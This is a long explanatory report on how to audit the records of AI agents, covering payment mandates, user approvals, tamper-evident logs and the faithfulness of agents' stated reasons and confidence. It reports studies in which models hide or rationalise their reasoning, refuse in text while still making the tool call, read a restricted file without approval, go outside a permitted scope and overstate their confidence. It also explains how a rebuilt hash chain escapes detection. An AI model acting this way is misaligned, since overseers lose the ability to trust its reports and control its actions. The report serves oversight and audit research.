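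A permission can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose the user who wanted shoes below $100 buys a pair in a shop the next day and forgets about the agent. Three weeks later the price drops and the agent orders a second pair. The signature is genuine and the price is within the limit, but the mandate is evidence only of what the user wanted three weeks earlier. More generally, according to an individual draft on the IETF's website, the limits in Verifiable Intent do not tie an action to the state of the world when the agent carries it out.

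AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Visa also requires an expiry date on instructions, although a cardholder's consent to repeated orders can run until someone changes or cancels it. A short expiry reduces the risk, but it would prevent the agent from waiting months for a price to fall, which is one of the main reasons to use an agent. Goodwin recommends letting users narrow or withdraw permission easily, with the change taking effect before the next transaction. If a user had not withdrawn permission, that would then be some evidence that they still agreed, though weak evidence if they had forgotten the permission existed.

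### What a click shows about attention

An approval is also weaker evidence if the approver did not read the request, a familiar problem with signed consent forms in medicine. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

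Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

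Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the reviewer had allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so people protecting their own systems might do better. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall over the course of a session, since the stakes were equally artificial throughout. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. But the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work people do in each.

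A click may add little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and a reviewer approves 97 per cent of the safe commands and, as in the experiment, 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones. About 0.9 per cent of the approved commands would then be dangerous, compared with 1 per cent before review. The click would still show that the person could have refused, which may be enough to satisfy a company rule or to allocate a loss under a contract. It would be poor evidence that the person knew of the danger and accepted it.

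Many users also stop giving individual approvals. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An investigator examining a later action under such a setting would find a standing permission but no decision about the action itself.

### Fewer requests, ranked by risk

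These figures may come from asking too often. If people had to approve only a few actions, chosen because they were risky, each approval might mean more. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of whole plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach and not because they have spotted a danger.

Claude Code's auto mode ranks actions in this way. The agent can read files and edit project files without review, while the automated reviewer checks actions that could do more damage. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions manually again. For payments, Goodwin suggests pausing for confirmation when the merchant is unusual, the amount is atypical or the payment method is new.

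Anthropic's experiment supports only part of this reply. Reviewers did worse as requests accumulated, so making fewer requests should help. But even early in a session they missed about five in six dangerous commands, which suggests that the requests also need to make the danger easier to see. The experiment did not test rare requests with a specific warning, so it is unclear how much better people would do with them.

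Ranking also relies more on whatever does the ranking. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had exceeded users' instructions, Anthropic's reviewer let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that the developers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said or approved earlier as covering the new action. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

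A system that looked only for odd amounts or new suppliers would have let the supplier's payment through, because the amount was correct and the supplier was familiar. A check against earlier payments could have produced the message "this account differs from the one used for this supplier's previous invoices". If the manager had clicked to approve after reading that message, the click would be much better evidence that the manager knew about the change. It could also be evidence of the manager's own negligence.

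## Whether the record is intact and complete

A warning followed by a click would be evidence against the manager, and perhaps against the company, so someone might later want the warning removed from the record. An auditor therefore has to check integrity, meaning nobody has changed the stored entries, and completeness, meaning the software recorded every relevant event.

### Three entries in a hash chain

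Suppose the log of the €48,000 payment is a hash chain with three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning shown: account differs from earlier invoices | None | a3f1 |
| 2 | Manager approves invoice 1187 | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | €48,000 sent | 7c20 | e95b |

After the fraud is discovered, an employee changes entry 1 to "No warning shown". The hash of the new text is 5d88, but entry 2 still contains the original hash, a3f1. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch and can trace it to entry 1.

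The employee can still hide the change by recomputing the later entries. Putting 5d88 into entry 2 changes that entry's hash, so entry 3 needs a new stored value, which changes its hash in turn. Once every later entry is updated, the chain is consistent. If the entries are signed, the employee also needs the private key to sign the new versions, but that may be no obstacle if the company holds the key. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident log, explicitly excludes this case from its guarantee, stating that the chain alone offers no defence against someone who controls the storage and recomputes everything.

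Leaving something out is even easier. If the software never writes the warning, the chain begins with the manager's approval, and every hash and signature in it is correct. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with aider, a programming agent, by adding a hash chain to its record and making the software write false records in 28 runs. The chain verified in all 28, although the software had omitted a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14.

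### Checkpoints kept elsewhere

An outsider can detect a rebuilt chain by keeping a copy of its latest hash, known as a checkpoint. If the company had sent e95b to its auditor on the day of the payment, the employee's new version would end in a different hash and the auditor would notice. The checkpoint covers all earlier entries without revealing what they contain. It doesn't protect entries written after it, so a company that sends a checkpoint every evening can still rewrite the current day's entries.

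A transparency service offers this kind of protection to many organisations. It adds signed statements to a log that it can extend but not rewrite, and returns receipts that others can verify. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead places its checkpoints on a blockchain. Some products are open source, including one that Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes as an audit trail "the vendor runs but cannot edit". Even if the vendor cannot edit the trail, some events may never reach it. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal.

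Numbering the entries can reveal some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), separate software observes an agent's model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory changes and delegations. It numbers the entries in each of these channels separately, so if entry 43 follows entry 41, an auditor can see that one is missing. This works only for the channels the software observes.

### Who holds the signing key

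The value of a signature depends on who could have made it. Draft 04 of Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive sets three conformance levels for the enforcement component, which differ mainly in how well they protect the signing key and the component itself from the agent.

| Level | Where the component runs | Who can use the key | Sato's term for the protection against suppressed entries | Registration with a transparency service |
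|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Application | Inside the agent's program | The application | Probabilistic | Recommended |
| 2, Isolated | In a separate process | The component, but not the agent | Architectural | Required |
| 3, Kernel | In specialised, verifiable hardware | The component, only inside that hardware | Hardware-enforced | Required |

At Level 1, an attacker who takes over the agent's program may be able to sign entries too. At Level 2, the attacker has to break into the component separately. At Level 3, outsiders can verify what software the hardware is running, and the key works only on that hardware. Each signature includes its level, so an auditor can tell which protection applied.

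Level 2 protects the key from the agent but not necessarily from the operator, which runs both processes. That matters if the operator uses its own log as evidence against a supplier or software vendor. Registration helps, because the operator would have to explain why its log no longer matches the registered version. Sato also expects registration to let outsiders detect suppressed entries at Level 1. It can if someone removes an entry after registering it, but if the software omits an action before registering the record, the service has no complete version to compare it with.

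### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao approaches the problem from the claims that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Under Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
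- the rule for deciding whether the claim holds

In professional assurance work, an accountant has to establish that there are suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before accepting an engagement. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before an auditor has opened any logs.

The earlier framework by Nian and colleagues was for judging one action at a time. Zhao extends it to claims about many actions, with three possible verdicts. A claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

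Auditors of ordinary accounts already work in much this way, but agents often write their own logs and record their own approvals. Zhao therefore adds three conditions for supporting a claim:

- **An independent record.** Evidence from outside the audited party must rule out unrecorded violations, for example the log of a gateway that every email has to pass through.
- **Authorisation tied to the action's arguments.** Arguments are the details that determine an action's effect, such as a recipient or an amount. If the policy requires a person to approve them, independent records must show that someone did.
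- **Completeness tested apart from integrity.** Verifying signatures is not enough, so the auditor must also compare the log with a record that the agent does not write.

### One firm's emails in March

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy, P-7, requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash, and one grant may cover a batch of documents. The claim is that every such email the agent sent in March complied with version 3 of P-7.

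The auditor needs the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Zhao considers five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address | Claim undecidable: a configuration does not show what the agent sent |
| B | Email tx-19: all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment; approval came at 10:02:11 and delivery at 10:02:15 | This email complied; the others still need checking |
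| C | Email tx-23: a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a recorded delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | Violation: claim contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31: the agent's entry names no grant and lacks the identifier that links the logs; the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

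In state C, a user called Alvarez apparently confirmed the email in the chat window. The auditor can report that the interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but P-7 requires a grant and the server had none. Alvarez may still have wanted to send the email. The verdict contradicts the claim for the whole of March, and would do so even if the firm had lost the records of other emails.

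No surviving record contains a grant for tx-23 or tx-31. The server's log was complete for tx-23, so the missing grant shows that nobody issued one. For tx-31, the grant may have been in the part of the log that the firm lost. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure and considers it an error to report tx-31 as a violation of P-7.

The agent may have sent the fourth email in state E by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. To prevent this uncertainty, Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each email.

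### Why a confirmation is not a grant

Zhao's treatment of tx-23 draws on *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft about how agents identify themselves and obtain permission. Under the draft, confirmations an agent requests while working "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent must tie each one to a verifiable grant from the authorisation server. An IETF working group adopted the draft and in September replaced it with one called AIMS, which keeps this wording. AIMS therefore has more standing than Sato's individual draft, but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

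Like AP2's separate approval screen, this rule guards against a compromised agent, which could otherwise record a confirmation that nobody gave. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the server contact the user separately, for instance by phone notification. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this does not suit mid-task confirmations well and may need more design work.

The draft also requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven types of information: the agent's identity, the user or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision on it, the time and a reference number, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of permission. Zhao points out that this minimum does not include the action's arguments. A record of the €48,000 transfer could meet the minimum and show that the agent asked to make a payment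 and received permission, but omit the amount and the account number.

### Why some claims cannot be supported

Zhao also proves that a claim cannot be supported when certain evidence is missing. Each proof starts from two possible histories that leave the same records. If the claim is true in one and false in the other, any definite verdict based on those records would be wrong in one of them. A sound rule, meaning one that never gives a wrong definite verdict, must therefore return "undecidable".

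Suppose the agent's log for March shows two emails, both with valid grants. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out, so it cannot support the claim that every email had a grant. Signing the log or sending a checkpoint to an outsider does not help, because the missing email changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the audited party recorded an approval, the records would look the same whether or not a person gave it. If an independent server recorded the approval but not the recipient, the person might have approved a different recipient.

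Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence. The auditor only needs to show that one action in scope occurred and that a complete grant log contains no grant covering it.

These results assume that independent writers accurately record what passes through them, that the audited party cannot alter those writers' records, and that an approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's owner. They also assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Each assumption can fail in practice. A thief may use a manager's password, and a company suing its software vendor might have a reason to invent a mistake by the agent.

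Independence is also a matter of degree. In the email example, other teams run the server and the gateway, but they work for the same firm. That may be enough for an internal audit, though an outside claimant would probably prefer a record from the recipient's mail provider. Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

### How auditable current agents are

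Nian and colleagues looked for evidence that existing agents leave auditable records, and mostly found problems. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are only indirect evidence, since an auditor might still be able to reconstruct the actions of an agent with security flaws. More directly, only two of the existing approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident protection.

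Better records seem possible with little added delay. Nian and colleagues' own enforcement software, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. However, it recorded the immediate actor more reliably than the full chain of people and agents behind it.

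Another method hides statistical signals in the text that each agent generates, so that an investigator can later work out which agent wrote which part even if logs are missing. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text units correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, its attribution score was only 21 to 25 per cent, though the alternatives scored below 5. The method cannot restore a missing approval or repair an altered entry. All of this evidence comes from the researchers' own tools and from open-source projects, not from a complete audit of a working system.

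Dai and colleagues reviewed 16 agent frameworks. In all of them, only the software that ran the agent wrote its record, and an outsider could not check the record without trusting that software. Records were also sometimes incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

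Careful reading did not reliably identify altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one language model detected 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another model detected 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

Comparison with an independent record worked far better. Dai and colleagues used a separate program to log the messages between the agent's software and the model, along with the processes and file changes on the computer. Comparing the agent's record with this log, under rules fixed in advance, exposed 64 of 66 alterations. It also flagged 15 of 84 unaltered records, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent had lost tool calls from them. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls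 matched the separate log exactly, which would make it hard for an operator to falsify the logged model calls unnoticed.

The rules needed some tuning to reach this accuracy. In an earlier test, with the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had listed beforehand, they raised alerts on 37 of 115 unaltered records. The tasks were also programming jobs that took up to seven minutes. For a payment agent, the obvious independent record is the bank's.

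### Three claims about the supplier payment

Suppose the insurer asks the company to support three claims about the month of the fraud. Before looking at the evidence, they agree on the policy, the records and the decision rule for each claim.

The company first claims that a manager approved every payment above €10,000. If the policy requires a grant that names only the invoice and the amount, and the authorisation server recorded the manager's click as such a grant, the €48,000 payment complied. The claim is then supported if every other payment above €10,000 on the bank's statement also matches a grant. If the policy also requires the grant to name the account, the €48,000 payment contradicts the claim, because the manager's screen did not show the account. If the click appears only in the agent's own log, the payment, like tx-23, contradicts the claim under either policy, as long as the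 server's log is complete.

The company also claims that someone telephoned the supplier to confirm every change of bank details. The agent's record has no field for calls, so it is not evidence for or against this claim. The absence of a call to the supplier in the office telephone system would contradict the claim only if staff could not have used their mobiles.

Finally, the company claims that the agent's log contains every payment the agent made from the company's main account. The bank's statement is a good independent record to check this against. If it lists 212 transfers and the log has 212 matching entries, the claim is supported. If the statement lists a 213th transfer and employees share the agent's login, the claim cannot be decided until the bank or the company establishes who sent it. The transfer to the fraudster would not count against the claim, because the agent logged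 it correctly.

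## Whether the stated reasons and risks are the real ones

A bank statement can confirm that the agent sent €48,000 and to which account, but the stated reason for the payment comes from the agent alone. Its value as evidence depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what actually produced the behaviour.

### Computation, trace and declaration

An agent's reason for acting can differ between its declaration, its reasoning trace, and the computation that produces both. The computation is the arithmetic a model performs on its inputs to produce each piece of text. In the payment case, the computation took the account number from the supplier's data, and that source was not in the declaration.

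Researchers cannot easily read a model's reasons from its computation, so they usually look for behaviour that does not fit its stated reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists signs such as steps that contradict the final answer, or a hint that changes the answer and leads the model to argue for the new one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a trace can mislead its reader and matches each to a test.

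| How the trace misleads | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a plausible justification | Add a cue that changes the answer | The trace does not mention the cue |
| The model needs to write something in order to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Remove or alter parts of the trace | Performance does not fall as expected |
| The choice or order of words carries hidden information | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | Performance falls |

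No single test detects all three problems, so a good score on one of them is limited reassurance.

### Planting a hint

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that traces did so in 25 per cent of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs of candour.

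Both models are now old. Young tested the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 and several newer ones, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which traces acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, the traces acknowledged it 53.9 per cent of the time.

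These rates are approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Rates also vary greatly with the type of influence. In another experiment, by Cornish and Rogers and cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

Young's most relevant result for declared-intent records is that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed them. A declaration is more like the answer than the trace, since it is also a short text that the model writes for somebody else. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had asked these models to list their reasons, and an agent that has to fill in a field for its reasons might disclose more. But the result is a good reason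 to keep the trace as well as the declaration.

If the company had saved the agent's inputs, an investigator could run a similar test on the supplier payment, giving one copy of the agent the fraudster's bank details and another the original ones. The copies would presumably pay different accounts, which would show that the new details determined where the money went. The declaration cited only the instruction to pay invoice 1187, so it would count as unfaithful by the standard of the hint test, although nothing in it was false.

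One run of each copy would not be enough, because a model can give different outputs and explanations for identical inputs (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

### Shorter traces in newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much a reader can learn from the model's trace. In some of the tests, OpenAI changed the inputs and had a second model judge from the trace whether the change had influenced the answer. GPT-6 Astra's traces revealed less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty.

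Most of the difference disappeared when the traces were equally long. It persisted in a test on destructive actions and in a test of how a patient's opinion influences answers to health questions. In both, the change shifted the model's answers, but the trace contained an "independent-looking rationale". In an impossible coding task, GPT-6 Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment.

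The same tests complicate Young's finding about answers. On the patient-opinion questions, GPT-6 Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, even though its traces revealed less. An investigator therefore has to compare the trace with the final answer, because the trace does not always disclose more.

OpenAI also tested how well models follow instructions about the trace itself, such as avoiding certain words. With traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the model was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. This ability makes an innocent-looking trace weaker evidence, although the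 test does not show that models do this unprompted.

Reports from other developers are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but describes the traces as readable and informative. None of the three companies publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

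### Tasks that need written reasoning

Some evidence also favours traces. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps must appear somewhere in its text. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra could hide such reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated writing. Davies and Bearman cite an earlier paper by Emmons and colleagues whose title states a similar result: *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A trace should therefore be fairly good evidence of how an agent reconciled, say, 40 invoices in three currencies, because the agent could hardly have done so without writing out the steps.

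Many disputed actions are simple ones, such as copying an account number into a payment request, that an agent can take with little or no written reasoning. The range of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning is growing. On easy tasks, much of the reasoning they do write may have no effect on what they do. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on school mathematics and on judging whether a review was positive, removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which training rewards successful attempts, depended more on what they wrote.

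A stated reason can also be useful without being a full account of the computation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. A model might assess a patient for heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

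gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation would have added 9 of the 30 points available, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

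However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled every model that used them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the people involved, it intervened. An investigator usually has one declaration about one event and cannot tell from the text whether it is misleading.

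### Declared plans and the tool calls that followed

Most of these experiments used questions with a fixed set of answers. An agent also acts, so comparing its actions with what it had declared is a more direct test.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and state each decision before acting on it. The action differed from the stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang used software to extract the decision from free text instead of a labelled line, the apparent mismatch rose to between 22 and 26 per cent for the Claude and Gemini models, because the software often extracted an option the model had mentioned but rejected. Fixed fields like those in Sato's format avoid this problem.

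The connection between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. In a further test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify staying in the hand, and a rule for choosing between actions based on those figures. In one hand the figures were 0.42 and 0.167, and the rule was to raise if the first exceeded the second by more than 0.05. The rule therefore required a raise, but the model declared a call (matching the bet without increasing it), citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of the model's wrong decisions that Wang could analyse, a third broke its stated rule, and 99.5 per cent of those were too cautious. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share that broke its stated rule was only 8 per cent.

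If an agent gives RULE_BASED as its basis and records the rule and its inputs, an auditor can check whether the rule leads to the action without knowing anything about the agent's computation.

Agents are much less reliable over a whole plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that each wrote a plan and then carried it out with ordinary agent software that did not enforce it. The tasks included using websites and fixing software. A run counted as following the plan if the agent completed all the declared steps that the software could check, in order, even if it did other things in between. Between 12 and 68 per cent of runs met this standard, depending on the model and the type of task. Agents followed long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 59 per cent of plans with four or five steps but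 only 5 per cent of those with more than ten.

An agent that drops a plan may have a good reason, such as finding that a page no longer exists, so a departure does not show that the plan was insincere. But because agents can depart from their plans, a declaration made at the start of a long task is weak evidence of what happened later. Sato's requirement of a new declaration before each action reduces this problem. Oota and colleagues also built software that made the agent follow the type of plan it had declared, which raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 48 to 92 per cent.

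An agent's text can also be wrong about whether it acted at all. Gupta (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models the same harmful requests with and without access to tools. Between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests that a model had refused in chat got a different response when it had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) uses the phrase "The text says no; the tool call says yes" to describe cases in which a model refuses a request in its text while making the tool call for it.

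*Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) describes a case in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, said in its final response that it could not carry out a request. Its tool calls show that it had asked for approval, created an audit log entry and then read a restricted file without meeting the approval condition. An auditor who saw only the response and knew that an audit entry existed might conclude that the controls had worked. Agents have also given false accounts in real incidents, which is another reason to start from the tool calls.

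### Confidence and calibration

The declaration's confidence figure is a prediction, so it needs a different kind of test. An auditor tests calibration by comparing declared figures with outcomes, as in this table of hypothetical results for 200 payments.

| Declared confidence | Payments | Correct payments | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 60% |

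The declared figures implied 33 mistakes, but the company got 44, a third more. The figures still have some value, since the agent was right more often when it declared a higher one. The company could correct them by treating 0.80 as 0.70, but it would first have to define a correct payment. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that the figure at each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because several actions may be reasonable at a given step. In Sato's field, the agent instead records how sure it is that an action is appropriate, which is harder to score.

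Agents tend to be far too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model had completed each of 100 difficult programming tasks. On average, GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73 per cent success when the true rate was 35, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77 against 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 against 27.

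Those estimates were made after the work was done. Estimates made beforehand, as in a declared-intent record, were also too high, and Gemini's averaged 99 per cent. They were little better than guessing at predicting which tasks would succeed. In pairs of one successful and one failed task, GPT's estimate was higher for the successful one about 62 per cent of the time, Claude's 64 per cent and Gemini's 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

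Across all the models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for tasks that failed were 0.7 or higher. High estimates like the payment agent's 0.93 are therefore common before a failure and are weak evidence that the agent had good grounds.

The wording of the question also changed the answer. One reviewing agent gave a software fix an 85 per cent chance of being correct. Another, which had been told to look for faults, noticed that part of the program would ignore the fix and put the chance at 25 per cent. The fix failed. An expert witness would want the record to include the prompt as well as the number.

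Newer work supports this. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) found that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average, though better information improved their calibration. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, got better confidence estimates by calculating them from the agent's behaviour over a whole run. Those estimates could help an operator decide which finished tasks to check, but they are not available before the agent acts.

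### Success is not the same as safety

Kaddour and colleagues measured success, so their results do not carry over directly to an agent's estimate of harm. An agent can be rightly confident that it will succeed in deleting a database that it should not delete. Estimates of harm are also hard to check because serious harm is rare. If an agent declares a risk of one in 1,000 for each action, and 1,000 actions pass without harm, the true risk could still plausibly be three in 1,000.

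An accurate warning might also have no effect on what the agent does. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same workplace scenarios in two tasks, judging whether policy allowed an action and choosing between possible tool calls. The models sometimes judged correctly that an action should be blocked but still preferred it when choosing a tool call. When Chen and colleagues altered the models' internal states, changes that pushed the judgement towards "block" had only 1 to 4 per cent as much effect on the choice of action as changes aimed at the choice itself. The experiment scored the models' preferences between listed options, and the models did not carry out any actions.

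GPT-6 Astra, a larger and newer model, has shown something similar in simulations. OpenAI's system card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model worked on difficult cybersecurity exercises. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to lead it outside the permitted scope, it considered the scope in its trace every time but still often went outside it. An investigator who finds "risk: high" in a declaration, followed by the action, should not assume that someone has tampered with the log. The entry may be good evidence that a warning was available to the operator's software before the harm occurred.

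### When permission depends on the number

A confidence threshold, like the one in Sato's rule for closing bookings, gives the agent a reason to overstate its confidence. Some overstatement occurs even without a threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was too high but still useful for ranking. It suggests that an agent already committed to an action has "an incentive to justify rather than critique it".

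Suppose an agent declares 0.9 confidence that each of 60 payments is correct and 0.6 for each of 40 others, and both figures are accurate. A rule that approves payments declared at 0.8 or higher would let through the 60, and 6 of them would be wrong. If the agent then learns to declare 0.8 in place of 0.6, all 100 go through and 22 are wrong. Calibration results from before the rule would no longer apply, and an auditor who relied on them would expect only 14 errors.

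Training can have a similar effect on stated reasons. If a developer penalises certain content in a model's trace, the model may learn to leave out that content while continuing the behaviour it describes.

An operator can reduce the problem by assessing the risk with a separate system that gains nothing when the action goes ahead. The operator could still use the agent's declared confidence to stop an action or refer it to a person. An agent has little reason to understate its confidence if that only causes delay, so a low figure is more believable than a high one.

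### How far a declaration should change a suspicion

Stated reasons have a similar asymmetry, and hypothetical numbers can illustrate its size. Suppose an investigator is reviewing 1,000 payments and suspects that 10 per cent were improper, meaning that the agent acted for a reason the company's rules forbid, such as an instruction hidden in an email. Assume that the agent declares an innocent reason for 98 per cent of proper payments and 75 per cent of improper ones. For the rest, it declares a forbidden reason, which amounts to an admission.

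| | Improper payments | Proper payments | Share improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Agent declares an innocent reason | 75 | 882 | 7.8% |
| Agent makes an admission | 25 | 18 | 58.1% |

An innocent declaration lowers the probability that the payment was improper only from 10 per cent to about 8, because the agent would probably have written the same thing if it had been improper. An admission raises the probability to about 58 per cent. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often a statement appears in improper cases divided by how often it appears in proper ones. The ratio is 0.77 for an innocent reason (75 ÷ 98) and 12.5 for an admission (25 ÷ 2).

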